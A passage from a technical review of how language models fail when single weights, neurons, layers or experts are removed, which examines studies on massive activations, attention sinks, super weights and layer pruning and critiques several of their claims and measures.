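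A rough calculation shows how zeroing affects the fourth step. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values at the first token average 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the vector a length of about 2,970. Normalisation rescales the vector to a length of $\sqrt{4096}=64$, so it multiplies every coordinate by about 0.022. Suppose the other coordinates have a typical size of 0.5 and a combined length of 32. Without the two massive values, normalisation would multiply these coordinates by 2, about ninety times as much. Later blocks would then receive the token's ordinary content at full strength where they normally receive a constant.

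The heads that used the token as a sink would also shift their attention to other tokens. Suppose a head scores the first token at 8 and each of ninety-nine others at 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the first token gets $e^8/(e^8+99)$, or 97%, and the others share 3%. If the first token's score falls to 0, the others share 99%, and the head adds about thirty times as much of their content to the stream. A collapse is unsurprising when many heads in many layers do this at once.

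A model can also collapse if it loses the sink, even with all its neurons intact. To save memory, some systems discard the oldest tokens from the store that attention reads. Rizwan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which perplexity rose by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens were discarded. Keeping just four of them returned perplexity to its previous level.

Training can produce attention sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their normalisation, each on 100 billion tokens. The sink index in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

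| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink index | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| An element-wise squashing function instead | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

These models predicted text about as well when their largest activation was 92 as when it was 3,818. The massive values are therefore only one way to provide a sink, one that standard normalisation makes more likely. A language model can learn to work without them, but a model that has already trained with them depends on them because its other weights have adapted to them.

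### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2025), Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight could raise a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. They called such weights super weights and found them by looking for spikes in the activations during one pass through the model.

The reported super weights lie in the last of the three matrices in an MLP block. The "gate" and "up" matrices each compute a set of values from the input, and the block multiplies the two sets together, after passing the gate values through a non-linear function. The "down" matrix then converts the products into an update to the residual stream. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the two values for hidden unit $i$, the update to coordinate $k$ is

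$$\text{update}_k = \sum_i W_{k,i}\; g_i\, u_i$$

A single weight $W_{k,i}$ can dominate this sum if it is unusually large and both values are also large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this combination in the coordinates with massive activations. Removing a super weight therefore probably prevents a massive activation from forming, which would cause the same failure as removing the activation itself.

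In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models. ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice test of school science with four options per question.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09, 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% |
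| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59, 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48, 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08, infinite | 80.3%, 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44, infinite | 80.8%, 25.1% |

The original claim holds in all five models, but how damaged OLMo-7B appears depends heavily on the measure. By perplexity, both damaged OLMo models were hardly better than a uniform guess over their vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Yet OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, keeping almost three quarters of its original advantage over guessing. The test counts the answer with the lowest perplexity, out of four, as the model's choice. If damage makes all four answers much less probable by a similar factor, their order and the model's choice stay the same.

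Subramanian and colleagues attribute OLMo-7B's smaller loss of accuracy to its greater capacity. Capacity alone can't explain this, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are about as large and their accuracy fell to chance.

In five further models, zeroing two weights had no effect. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, had a perplexity of 11.96 before and after. The researchers conclude in the abstract that the phenomenon doesn't apply to all language models, but they chose these weights differently, by taking the largest ones in the down matrices. A large weight has little effect if the values it multiplies are small. Removing Qwen2.5-1.5B's largest weights did no harm, although they are larger than OLMo-1B's (1.20 versus 0.83). The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that ranking weights by size may miss the critical ones.

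Two of the five unaffected models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, collapsed in another study when researchers zeroed four outputs of their down matrices. These models therefore have a small critical part, though they may still lack a single critical weight, because each output depends on thousands of weights. Searching all ten models the same way, by activation spikes and by size, would settle how general super weights are.

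Super weights also can't be changed much on their own without harming the model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top 100 to 8,192 of them in OLMo-1B, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to about 25%. Training 4,096 random positions in the same matrices raised accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%, though in a single run. One would expect this if the rest of the network had adapted to a constant that the super weights help set.

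### The search for critical neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, the study that found the four critical outputs, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) search for "critical neurons" in 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They first run a 30-token text through the model, then run it 100 more times with random noise added to the tokens' starting vectors, and rank the neurons by how much their activations change on average. They then zero the neurons cumulatively from the top of the ranking until perplexity on the text has risen tenfold.

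The table shows five of the models, with perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles and the vocabulary size as a benchmark.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ | 256,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 | 128,256 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 22,100 | 128,256 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 | 152,064 |
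| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 | 152,064 |

The table shows that perplexity rose about 2,200-fold in Qwen2.5-72B, a little over three orders of magnitude, and by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, a model a tenth of the size. This contradicts the abstract and the list of key findings, which describe a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude in a 72-billion-parameter model.

In 11 of the 21 models, perplexity after the ablation was still below the vocabulary size, so they did better on average than a uniform guess. The other ten did worse, which requires confident wrong predictions. Qwen2.5-32B barely collapsed. Raising its perplexity tenfold required zeroing 45 neurons, and zeroing more than 1,000 did not raise it a hundredfold.

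A model can be useless even when its perplexity is below the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B answered simple questions with strings of stray symbols, and Llama-3.3-70B answered with rows of backslashes. Both models and the distilled DeepSeek model scored zero on all seven benchmarks the researchers tried. Random guessing would score 25% on one of these, which has four options, but the scoring required a readable answer in a fixed format. The zeros therefore show that the models could no longer write, but not whether they could still recognise correct answers.

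### What the study counts as a neuron

Most of the critical neurons are in the down matrices of the first and last few layers. A down matrix outputs one number for each coordinate of the residual stream, so a critical neuron there appears to be one coordinate of the MLP's update rather than one of the MLP's hidden units. Qin and colleagues set the neuron's output to zero at every token.

It is unclear how the paper counts 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model. The ratios in its table imply about 234 million neurons for a 7-billion-parameter model, but LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 hidden units each, about 352,000 in all, and its down matrices have a total of 131,072 outputs. The count may include each neuron more than once, perhaps once for every token. "Three in a billion" overstates the rarity, though three outputs out of a few hundred thousand are still remarkably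 few.

The critical neurons and weights lie in nearly the same places as massive activations, in the early MLP blocks that write to the residual stream and the late blocks that cancel those writes. Massive activations hardly depend on the input. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found the same three critical neurons in one model whether the text was English, French, German, Chinese or Spanish. Masking the same neurons also ruined differently fine-tuned versions of a model.

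The ranking method would also tend to favour these neurons. The noise has a standard deviation of 5, probably much larger than the typical value in a token's starting vector. If the noise turns the first token's vector away from the direction that triggers the massive activation, a value of several thousand disappears, and few other neurons can change by as much.

### Whether the collapse is a phase transition

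Qin and colleagues describe the failures as sharp phase transitions. In their main example, they asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B "What is the capital of France?" The model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.738 with one critical neuron masked, 0.457 with two, and 0.000005 with three, slightly below the 0.000008 of a uniform guess. "Paris" dropped from first place to 30,698th.

Unlike the threshold cliffs described earlier, this drop isn't an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong. The loss on this token goes from 0.30 to 0.78 and then to 12.2, so the third removal raises it more than twenty times as much as the second. But three removals can't show a phase transition, which is an abrupt change in a system with very many parts and becomes sharper as the system grows. The search also stops at the removal that pushes the rise past tenfold, so the last neuron in a small set will often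 appear to cause most of the damage.

Qin and colleagues tested how two small models depend on their four critical neurons by masking every combination of these neurons and measuring perplexity.

| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

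In the table, any one of the four neurons is nearly enough to keep the model working. This is redundancy, and the curve resembles the one predicted for full copies. The researchers instead interpret the result as cooperation in a tightly coupled circuit, in which each neuron depends on the others, but in that case losing any one should break the circuit, as with stages in series.

Normalisation could be a simple reason why one massive value would be enough. Suppose four coordinates each hold a value of 1,000 and the rest of the vector has length 30. The vector's length is 2,000 with all four massive values, 1,732 with three, 1,414 with two, 1,000 with one and 30 with none. As long as one remains, normalisation keeps the token's ordinary content very small.

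Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical neurons' outputs by various factors instead of removing them, which gives much more detail than counting neurons.

| Factor | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity | 5.54 | 5.52 | 6.09 | 2,194 | 3,850,230 | 25.8 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, perplexity | 7.97 | 7.90 | 9.91 | 11,940 | 21,948 | 126 | 401 |

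Both models work almost normally when these neurons are at half strength but fail at 30%, so there is a cliff in the strength of the signal rather than in the number of neurons. More surprisingly, reversing the sign does far less harm than zeroing. If later components simply added up the signal from these neurons, multiplying it by −1 would move the model twice as far from its normal state as multiplying it by 0. But a large value of either sign still dominates the length of the vector, so the model seems to depend mostly on the size of these values. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because a massive value at 30% of its usual strength should still dominate.

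Mild weakening may help slightly. Both models' perplexity fell a little at 0.8. Shi and colleagues weakened the influence of massive activations on attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking a tenth of the coordinates with the largest normalisation weights. The model's average accuracy on five tests rose from 64.4% to 64.9%.

### Tests for outliers of scale

Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons are not simply outliers of scale. They repeated the ablation at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision and got almost the same perplexities each time. This rules out rounding errors and overflow as the cause, but it cannot distinguish critical neurons from massive activations, which have the same value at all three precisions.

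They also report that the change in normalisation was exactly zero in every layer after masking. Masking that ruins a model's output must change the activations somewhere, so they probably compared the normalisation's stored weights, which masking can't affect. In another test, they removed normalisation from one layer at a time. The masked models still had perplexities between about 67,000 and 3.8 million, but without the perplexity of each model before masking, one can't tell how much of the damage came from the masking.

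One result counts against the explanation by massive activations. If the critical neurons are those with the largest activations, ranking neurons by activation size should find them. In three models of about 70 billion parameters it did not, and masking 1,000 neurons chosen this way raised perplexity only moderately. It remains uncertain whether critical neurons carry information or a constant. Setting them to their means, as Sun and colleagues did with massive activations, would test this, but Qin and colleagues report no such test.

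The other controls do show that the critical neurons are special. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking the 1,000 top-ranked neurons in the attention layers raised perplexity only from 13.5 to 14.8. Doing the same in the other MLP matrices raised it to 498, which is serious damage but far below the 386,563 from masking four outputs of the down matrices. Random removals in the up matrices usually did little. Over 100 random selections of 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity averaged 113 with a standard deviation of 191, so a few selections must have included important neurons.

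### Two stages of collapse in vision-language models

Models that describe pictures usually combine a vision network with a language model. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, tested which of the two parts is more fragile. They had two such models describe pictures of ten kinds of object and removed neurons in order of importance. They measured perplexity and the CLIP score, another model's estimate of how well a text matches a picture. Random pairs typically score between 15 and 22.

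Removing four outputs of the down matrices in LLaVA-1.5-7b's language model was enough to destroy the language model. For pictures of cars, perplexity rose from 2.26 to about 15,300. Repeated trials that removed four random neurons had negligible effect, although the paper gives no figures for this control.

Two of the four neurons are in the second layer and two are in the 31st. LLaVA's language model is a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, whose massive activations occupy two coordinates, start in the second layer and end in the 31st. The four neurons are therefore probably the outputs that write the two massive values and later cancel them. This evidence is circumstantial, and setting the four outputs to their means would test the explanation.

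Damaging the gate matrices caused what Lu and colleagues call a two-stage collapse. As they removed the first four neurons, the CLIP score for cars fell gradually from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed stable. When they removed the fifth, perplexity jumped and the model produced only the end-of-text token. They compare the first stage to expressive aphasia, in which a patient understands language but struggles to produce it.

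However, a CLIP score of 21 is already within the range of random pairs, and the descriptions at that point contained unintelligible words. By this measure, the model had declined gradually until it could no longer do the task, before the supposed collapse. The two stages appear partly because the two measures differ in sensitivity, as the box and naming scores do in DETR. Stable perplexity is also weak evidence that a model still understands.

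The vision parts were much harder to break. The researchers had to remove 17–30% of the vision network's neurons, or 61–97% of those in the module that connects it to the language model, to bring LLaVA's CLIP score below 22. Perplexity then rose at most fivefold, and the model could typically still write, but its text no longer matched the picture.

The other model, InstructBLIP, seemed much more robust. Its language model collapsed only after 1,000 to 14,400 removals in the down matrices, depending on the object. But the researchers ranked LLaVA's neurons by the size of the activation alone, and InstructBLIP's by that size multiplied by the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the activation would change the loss.

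Gradients can make a massive activation look unimportant. If $a$ is one coordinate of a vector and $r$ the length of the rest, normalisation turns $a$ into the value below, which changes with $a$ at the rate given on the right:

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,a}{\sqrt{a^2+r^2}}, \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{\sqrt d\,r^2}{(a^2+r^2)^{3/2}}$$

With $d=4096$, $a=2557$ and $r=32$, the slope is about 0.000004. For an ordinary activation of 0.5 in a vector of length 32, it is about 2. Even after multiplying each slope by the size of its activation, the result for the massive activation is about a hundred times smaller. A small change in a massive value makes almost no difference because the value still dominates the vector, but removing it has a large effect. Qin and colleagues likewise found that ranking by gradient missed the critical neurons in their three largest models. InstructBLIP may therefore appear robust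 only because the search missed its critical neurons.

### Gated attention

If these failures come from a constant that serves as an attention sink, a model without such a constant might not have them. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by factors between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token. When a head's output isn't useful, these factors can shrink it to near zero, so the head doesn't need to attend to a sink.

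Rizwan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which gating reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared a single gate, the activations also shrank, but 30.1% of the attention stayed on the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that gates computed from the current token nearly eliminated attention sinks and massive activations, with little effect on perplexity. Gating did not reproduce the effect in Rizwan and colleagues' own models, which have only about a million parameters, so the effect may depend on scale.

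A model with smaller activations may still have critical parts, because its dependence on a constant could move elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues trained models with extra learned vectors for attention to use as a default, massive activations did not develop, presumably because the extra vectors served the same purpose. Zeroing those vectors might be as destructive as zeroing massive activations. In a gated model, forcing a gate open would make its head write content that it normally suppresses. Because there are many gates, the damage might build up more gradually than when a few shared values are removed.

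None of the studies described here searched a gated model for critical neurons or super weights, so it remains unknown whether gating removes these points of failure. To find out, researchers would need to run the same search on two models that differ only in their gates, then compare the effects of zero and mean ablation on any neurons or weights it finds.

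## Removing whole layers and experts from language models

Engineers who want a cheaper language model often try removing whole layers, a practice called layer pruning. They look for the largest removal that does little harm, whereas researchers searching for critical neurons looked for the smallest one that destroys the model. After layers are removed, the remaining ones still receive most of their usual input, as in the residual image networks described above.

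*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov et al., 2024) reported that many of a model's deeper layers could be removed with little loss on multiple-choice tests, so these layers seemed largely redundant. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026), this and similar studies found that models missing 20–25% of their layers kept over 80% of their accuracy.

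Like ARC-Easy above, those tests usually score the model on which listed answer it assigns the highest probability, so it doesn't have to write anything. Later studies also had the damaged models write their own answers, and the results were much worse.

### Removing one layer at a time

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. When they scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the options, only the first few layers mattered much. When the models had to generate an answer, removing middle and deeper layers also lowered accuracy substantially. The questions and the damaged models were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the answers were obtained.

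Removing certain single layers of Qwen3-8B, such as 6, 23 or 35, sharply lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. The largest drop exceeded 50 percentage points. The pattern was similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. Within layer 35, removing certain single heads lowered the score by about 60 points, while removing most others barely changed it. Song and colleagues conclude that a few specialised heads in deep layers dominate reasoning.

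Another explanation fits two of the three layers. Qwen3-8B's layers are numbered from 0 to 35, so layer 6 is the seventh and layer 35 is the last. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that massive activations begin in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, which also has 36 layers. If Qwen3-8B is similar, removing its seventh layer may stop the attention sink from forming, and removing its last may leave massive values uncancelled. Either would disrupt far more than reasoning. Measuring the attention sink after each removal would test this conjecture.

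Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then tested the models on GSM8K, Python programming and summarization. A few layers, including early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama, could be removed with almost no effect. Removing others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and code. The depths of these layers varied with the model and the task. Summaries mostly held up, except when removing a layer made the model's text degenerate completely.

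Earlier studies had attributed failures of this kind to models getting stuck in loops. To check this, the researchers counted repeated four-token sequences. In Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely fluent when they removed layers around those most important for mathematics and code. In Mistral, removing layer 24 sharply increased repetition but did not lower scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it began repeating itself.

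The fluent text contained arithmetic errors. One damaged model was asked how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays 6 a day. It wrote that 32 × 6 is 364, when it is 192, and then that 364 × 7 is 2,448, when it is 2,548. The paper marks only the first mistake. Removing layer 23 of Qwen led to many more unbalanced brackets in code.

### Removing a quarter of the layers

Removing a quarter of the layers without retraining almost eliminates the ability to solve math word problems. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.3% to 0.9%, and Qwen's from 89.4% to 2.1%. Shrestha and colleagues then retrained all the weights of the damaged models on solutions that the intact models had generated for similar problems. Llama recovered to 51.5% and Qwen to 65.2%, but Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact.

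They also retrained damaged models on the intact models' answers to a broad set of prompts. They removed either the layers that changed the stream's direction least or the layers at the end. The table shows the share of the intact model's score that remained after retraining. The first coding test gives the model the beginning of a function, and the second gives it only a description.

| Model and layers removed | Multiple choice | Word problems | Code, function started | Code, description only | Summaries |
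|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, least change | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
| Llama, last layers | 90% | 63% | 56% | 25% | 3% |
| Mistral, least change | 82% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% |
| Mistral, last layers | 85% | 42% | 53% | 88% | 10% |

The two versions of Llama have similar multiple-choice scores, although one still writes summaries reasonably well and the other can hardly write them at all. Summarization held up after most single-layer removals, but here it has the lowest score in three of the four rows. The effect of removing one layer is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing eight.

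A low summary score doesn't prove that the missing layers were needed for summarising. When researchers removed the layers of Llama that changed their input least and retrained the model on a public set of instructions and answers, it kept 6% of its original summary score. When they replaced those answers with the intact model's own, it kept 86%. The prompts and the missing layers were the same in both cases, so the first version may have learned to answer in a style that scores poorly on the test.

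The multiple-choice column also overstates how much ability Llama kept, because guessing earns points. Five of the seven tests have about four options and the other two have two, so a model that only guessed would still get roughly half of Llama's original score. After accounting for guessing, the gap between the multiple-choice tests and the tests that require writing is smaller than the table suggests, but it remains. Llama kept about 80% of its advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice tests, compared with an average of 63% of its score on the writing tests.

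### Answers a model can select but not produce

A fair comparison of selecting and producing answers should use questions that the model could originally answer both ways. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a test from questions in nine languages, each with a passage that contains the answer. They damaged Qwen3-8B by zeroing half of its weights rather than removing layers. The damaged model could still select but no longer produce the answer to 39% of the Swahili questions that the intact model had got right both ways. The share was 12% in English and 50% in Bengali.

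For example, the intact model answered that the Azores were discovered around 1427. The damaged model wrote "the 15th century", which the test counts as wrong, but it still picked the right date from a list. The first token of the right answer had fallen to third in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Across all the questions that the model could now answer only by choosing from a list, the median rank of that token was 3.5, out of a vocabulary of 151,936.

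The damaged model could also find a right answer almost as often as the intact one when given ten tries. Damage lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always wrote its most probable token, but only from 57.0% to 56.3% when Wen and colleagues drew ten random answers and checked whether any was right. A user would still have to know which of the ten to believe. Adding one solved example to the prompt helped more directly, cutting the gap between the intact and damaged models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

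They conclude that pruning demotes answers instead of erasing them. In multiple choice, the right answer has to outscore only three wrong options, but in free writing it has to outscore every other token the model could produce. Its lead over the strongest rival therefore can't be larger in writing than in multiple choice, so demotion affects writing first. Suppose the right answer scores 10, the best listed rival 4 and the best unlisted one 9. If damage takes 2 off the right answer's score, it still wins the multiple-choice question by 4, but the model writes something else. Real answers often have several tokens, which complicates the calculation, but this explanation doesn't require separate mechanisms for recognising and producing an answer.

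In the smaller Qwen3 models, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as written accuracy, so the damage also pushed right answers below the wrong options listed. Size alone doesn't determine this, because Phi-3-mini, a small model from another family, showed the same pattern as Qwen3-8B. It could still select about half of its answers from a list but could no longer write them.

### Removing experts and parts of experts

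In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses the experts for each token. In each of its 24 layers, Qwen1.5-MoE has 60 experts and uses four per token. *Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) removed the experts that the router chose least often and measured accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test.

| Experts removed | None | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.3% | 54.2% | 26.3% | 23.0% |
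| GSM8K | 35.9% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| HumanEval | 32.6% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |

With a quarter of the experts removed, the model kept 91% of its MMLU score but only 13% of its GSM8K score and 6% of its HumanEval score. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU. A plot of MMLU alone would show the collapse between 25% and 50% of experts removed, but the model could already do almost no mathematics or programming at 25%.

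The choice of which experts to remove can matter more than the number removed. A second method ranks experts by the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, which estimates how much a small change to the weights would alter the predictions. When He and colleagues used it to remove half the experts from Qwen3-30B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.9% to 93.4%. When they removed half based on the router's choices, accuracy fell to 2.8%. The intact model probably scored low because it often left its reasoning unfinished, so the rise doesn't mean that removing experts gave the model more knowledge, but it does show that half the experts can be unnecessary for long mathematical answers. The result doesn't hold for every model, since the same ranking preserved only half of the GSM8K score in the older Qwen1.5-MoE.

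The largest contrast came from a much smaller removal, in which the researchers zeroed just 12 hidden units inside Qwen1.5-MoE's experts. They chose the top 12 units by the gradient ranking, using GSM8K's training problems. With 1,408 units in each expert, the model has about two million, although the paper also gives the total as 1.35 million.

| Test | Intact | 12 units zeroed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
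| CMMLU, knowledge in Chinese | 60.7% | 59.3% | 98% |
| CEval, knowledge in Chinese | 59.3% | 57.4% | 97% |
| MMLU | 59.3% | 53.4% | 90% |
| BBH, mixed reasoning | 30.7% | 23.6% | 77% |
| MBPP, programming | 24.6% | 17.0% | 69% |
| HumanEval | 32.6% | 4.3% | 13% |
| MATH, competition problems | 13.0% | 1.1% | 8% |
| GSM8K | 35.9% | 0.8% | 2% |

The paper's summary is that the model kept 90–98% of its performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests and 3–13% on tests that need long answers. The first range is right, but the second leaves out MBPP, where the model kept 69%, and slightly overstates the GSM8K result. Some of the difference between the two kinds of test may come from how the units were chosen, since the ranking used only mathematics problems.

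These 12 units look more like parts of an attention sink than units for mathematics. Their average activations were 7 to 450 times the median, and zeroing them reduced attention to the first token by about 70% in the middle layers. The damaged model often failed before attempting any mathematics. In 31% of cases it repeated the question, whole or garbled, and in 7.5% it wrote nothing.

The knowledge tests in this study also required the model to write, though usually only a single letter. On CMMLU, the intact model lost points in 24% of cases by copying out an option's text instead of giving its letter. The difference between recognising and producing an answer therefore can't explain the whole contrast. The two groups of tests also differ in answer length, which can make a small loss look like a collapse.

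### Small errors over many tokens

Suppose an answer is correct only if all $n$ of its tokens are correct, and each token is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then the answer is correct with probability $p^n$.

| Chance that one token is right | 20 tokens all right | 200 tokens all right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 98% | 67% | 2% |

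Damage that lowers the chance of getting a token right from 99.9% to 99% would be hard to detect in a test with one-letter answers. In a 200-token solution, it would cut accuracy from 82% to 13%. The arithmetic is the same as for the stages in series above, but here the stages are steps in the writing instead of parts of the network. A steep drop on long answers may therefore come from mild damage spread over the whole model.

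Real answers tolerate more errors than this. Many tokens have acceptable substitutes, and a model can correct its mistakes. If only 10 of the 200 tokens are critical, a 99% chance of getting each one right still gives about a 90% chance of getting all 10 right. This tolerance also helps explain why summarization holds up better than mathematics when a single layer is removed, since an odd word rarely ruins a summary.

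Compounding can't be the whole cause, because damaged models also get single tokens wrong. Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 problems with one-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy substantially. Removing a quarter of the layers reduced average accuracy across the three models to 29%; guessing among ten digits would give 10%. Retraining recovered only part of the loss. The Azores example and the empty answers from Qwen1.5-MoE are also failures at the first token.

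Small differences between layers could compound over many tokens to produce the sharp drops seen when single layers of Qwen3-8B are removed, even though these drops appear to support the rival view that particular layers carry reasoning. If removing one layer leaves each token with a 99.5% chance of being correct and removing another leaves 98%, accuracy on a 200-token solution is 37% and 2% respectively. The second layer would look indispensable on a graph of solution accuracy, though the two removals differ by only 1.5 percentage points per token.

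The one-digit test avoids this exaggeration, and some of Llama's layers still stood out. They were roughly the same layers whose removal hurt GSM8K scores most. This is good evidence that certain layers matter more than others for arithmetic, but weaker evidence that they perform reasoning, because adding three small numbers is only part of solving a word problem and the same layers may also matter for untested tasks.

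The two explanations can also work together. Llama solved 60% of the one-digit problems when intact and 50% after it lost a quarter of its layers and was retrained, so it kept five sixths of its accuracy. If a word problem needs four such calculations and each suffers equally, $(5/6)^4$ or 48% of the original accuracy remains. In this case, a specific loss of arithmetic ability compounds over the calculations. To distinguish this from general damage, one could feed the damaged model a correct solution token by token and record where its predictions go wrong. The errors would be concentrated on the results of calculations if the damage were specific, and scattered through the solution if it were general.

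### The decision margin from layer to layer

Compounding can't explain why multiple-choice accuracy itself eventually collapses, since those tests need no long answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, looked for the cause in the margin between the options. (This is a different group from the one that studied massive activations in Qwen3-4B.) They took the residual stream after each layer, applied the model's final normalisation and final matrix, and read off the scores of the options as if the model ended there. The decision margin at layer $l$ is the average over $N$ questions:

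$$DM(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(z_{i,c} - \max_{j\ne c} z_{i,j}\Big)$$

Here $z_{i,c}$ is the score of the correct option for question $i$, and $z_{i,j}$ is the score of another option.

In intact models, the margin stays negative through the early layers and then rises above zero within a short stretch of layers. It crosses zero at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The researchers call this the transition point, the layers before it the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase.

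The model does useful computation during the silent phase. When predictions are read out at any of Llama3-8B's first 13 layers, they favor the same option for almost every question. Between layers 13 and 18 the predictions spread over all the options, and then the correct one takes the lead. A negative margin therefore means only that the final matrix can't yet extract the answer from the residual stream, which may already contain the information in another form.

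Shi and colleagues then removed layers one at a time, always choosing the layer that changed the stream's direction least and then re-ranking the rest. If accuracy dropped too fast, they restarted from a different set of removed layers. In both Llama models, the first eleven layers removed came from the transition point or later. The twelfth came from the silent phase, and both models had collapsed by then. At the last remaining layer, the margin was negative.

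They argue that a damaged model collapses because too few layers remain for the margin to become positive. One comparison supports this. After half of Llama3-8B's layers were removed, its final activations, averaged over the text, most resembled those of layer 24 in the intact model. At the position where the model has to give its answer, they most resembled those of layer 9. The damaged model had processed the text fairly fully but had not got far towards a decision.

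Retraining partly restored the transition when 12 of Llama3-8B's 32 layers were removed, but when 13 or 14 were removed, the margin stayed negative even after retraining.

Adding random noise to the activations did more harm in the silent phase than in the decisive phase, which the researchers take as evidence that the silent phase is more fragile. This evidence is weaker because noise added early passes through more layers, each of which can amplify it.

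The main result is a correlation of −0.96 between the transition layer and the share of layers a model can lose before it collapses, so later transitions go with earlier collapse. But each data point pairs a task with one of only three models, and the models' transitions fall into two groups, at layers 18–19 and at layer 30. Two well-separated groups give a strong correlation whatever the pattern within them. In an invented example with six points, collapse comes at 34% and 38% of layers removed when the transition is at layer 18, at the same percentages for layer 19, and at 14% and 18% for layer 30. The correlation is −0.98, although moving the transition from layer 18 to 19 makes no difference. The result is therefore closer to one comparison, between two Llama models and one Qwen model, than to a law about transition layers. The three models also differ in many other ways.

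The fourth layer removed from Qwen3-4B was layer 2, deep in the silent phase, and the model had not collapsed at that point. This also contradicts the claim that pruning the silent phase causes immediate collapse.

The paper calls the transition a bottleneck and describes the collapse as a threshold effect. Its results from removing one or two layers of Llama3-8B help show which description fits better. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene.

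| Layers removed | 17 | 18 | 19 | 17 and 18 | 18 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 72.3% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 55.0% | 65.7% |
| HellaSwag | 47.4% | 65.0% | 71.9% | 37.6% | 51.0% |

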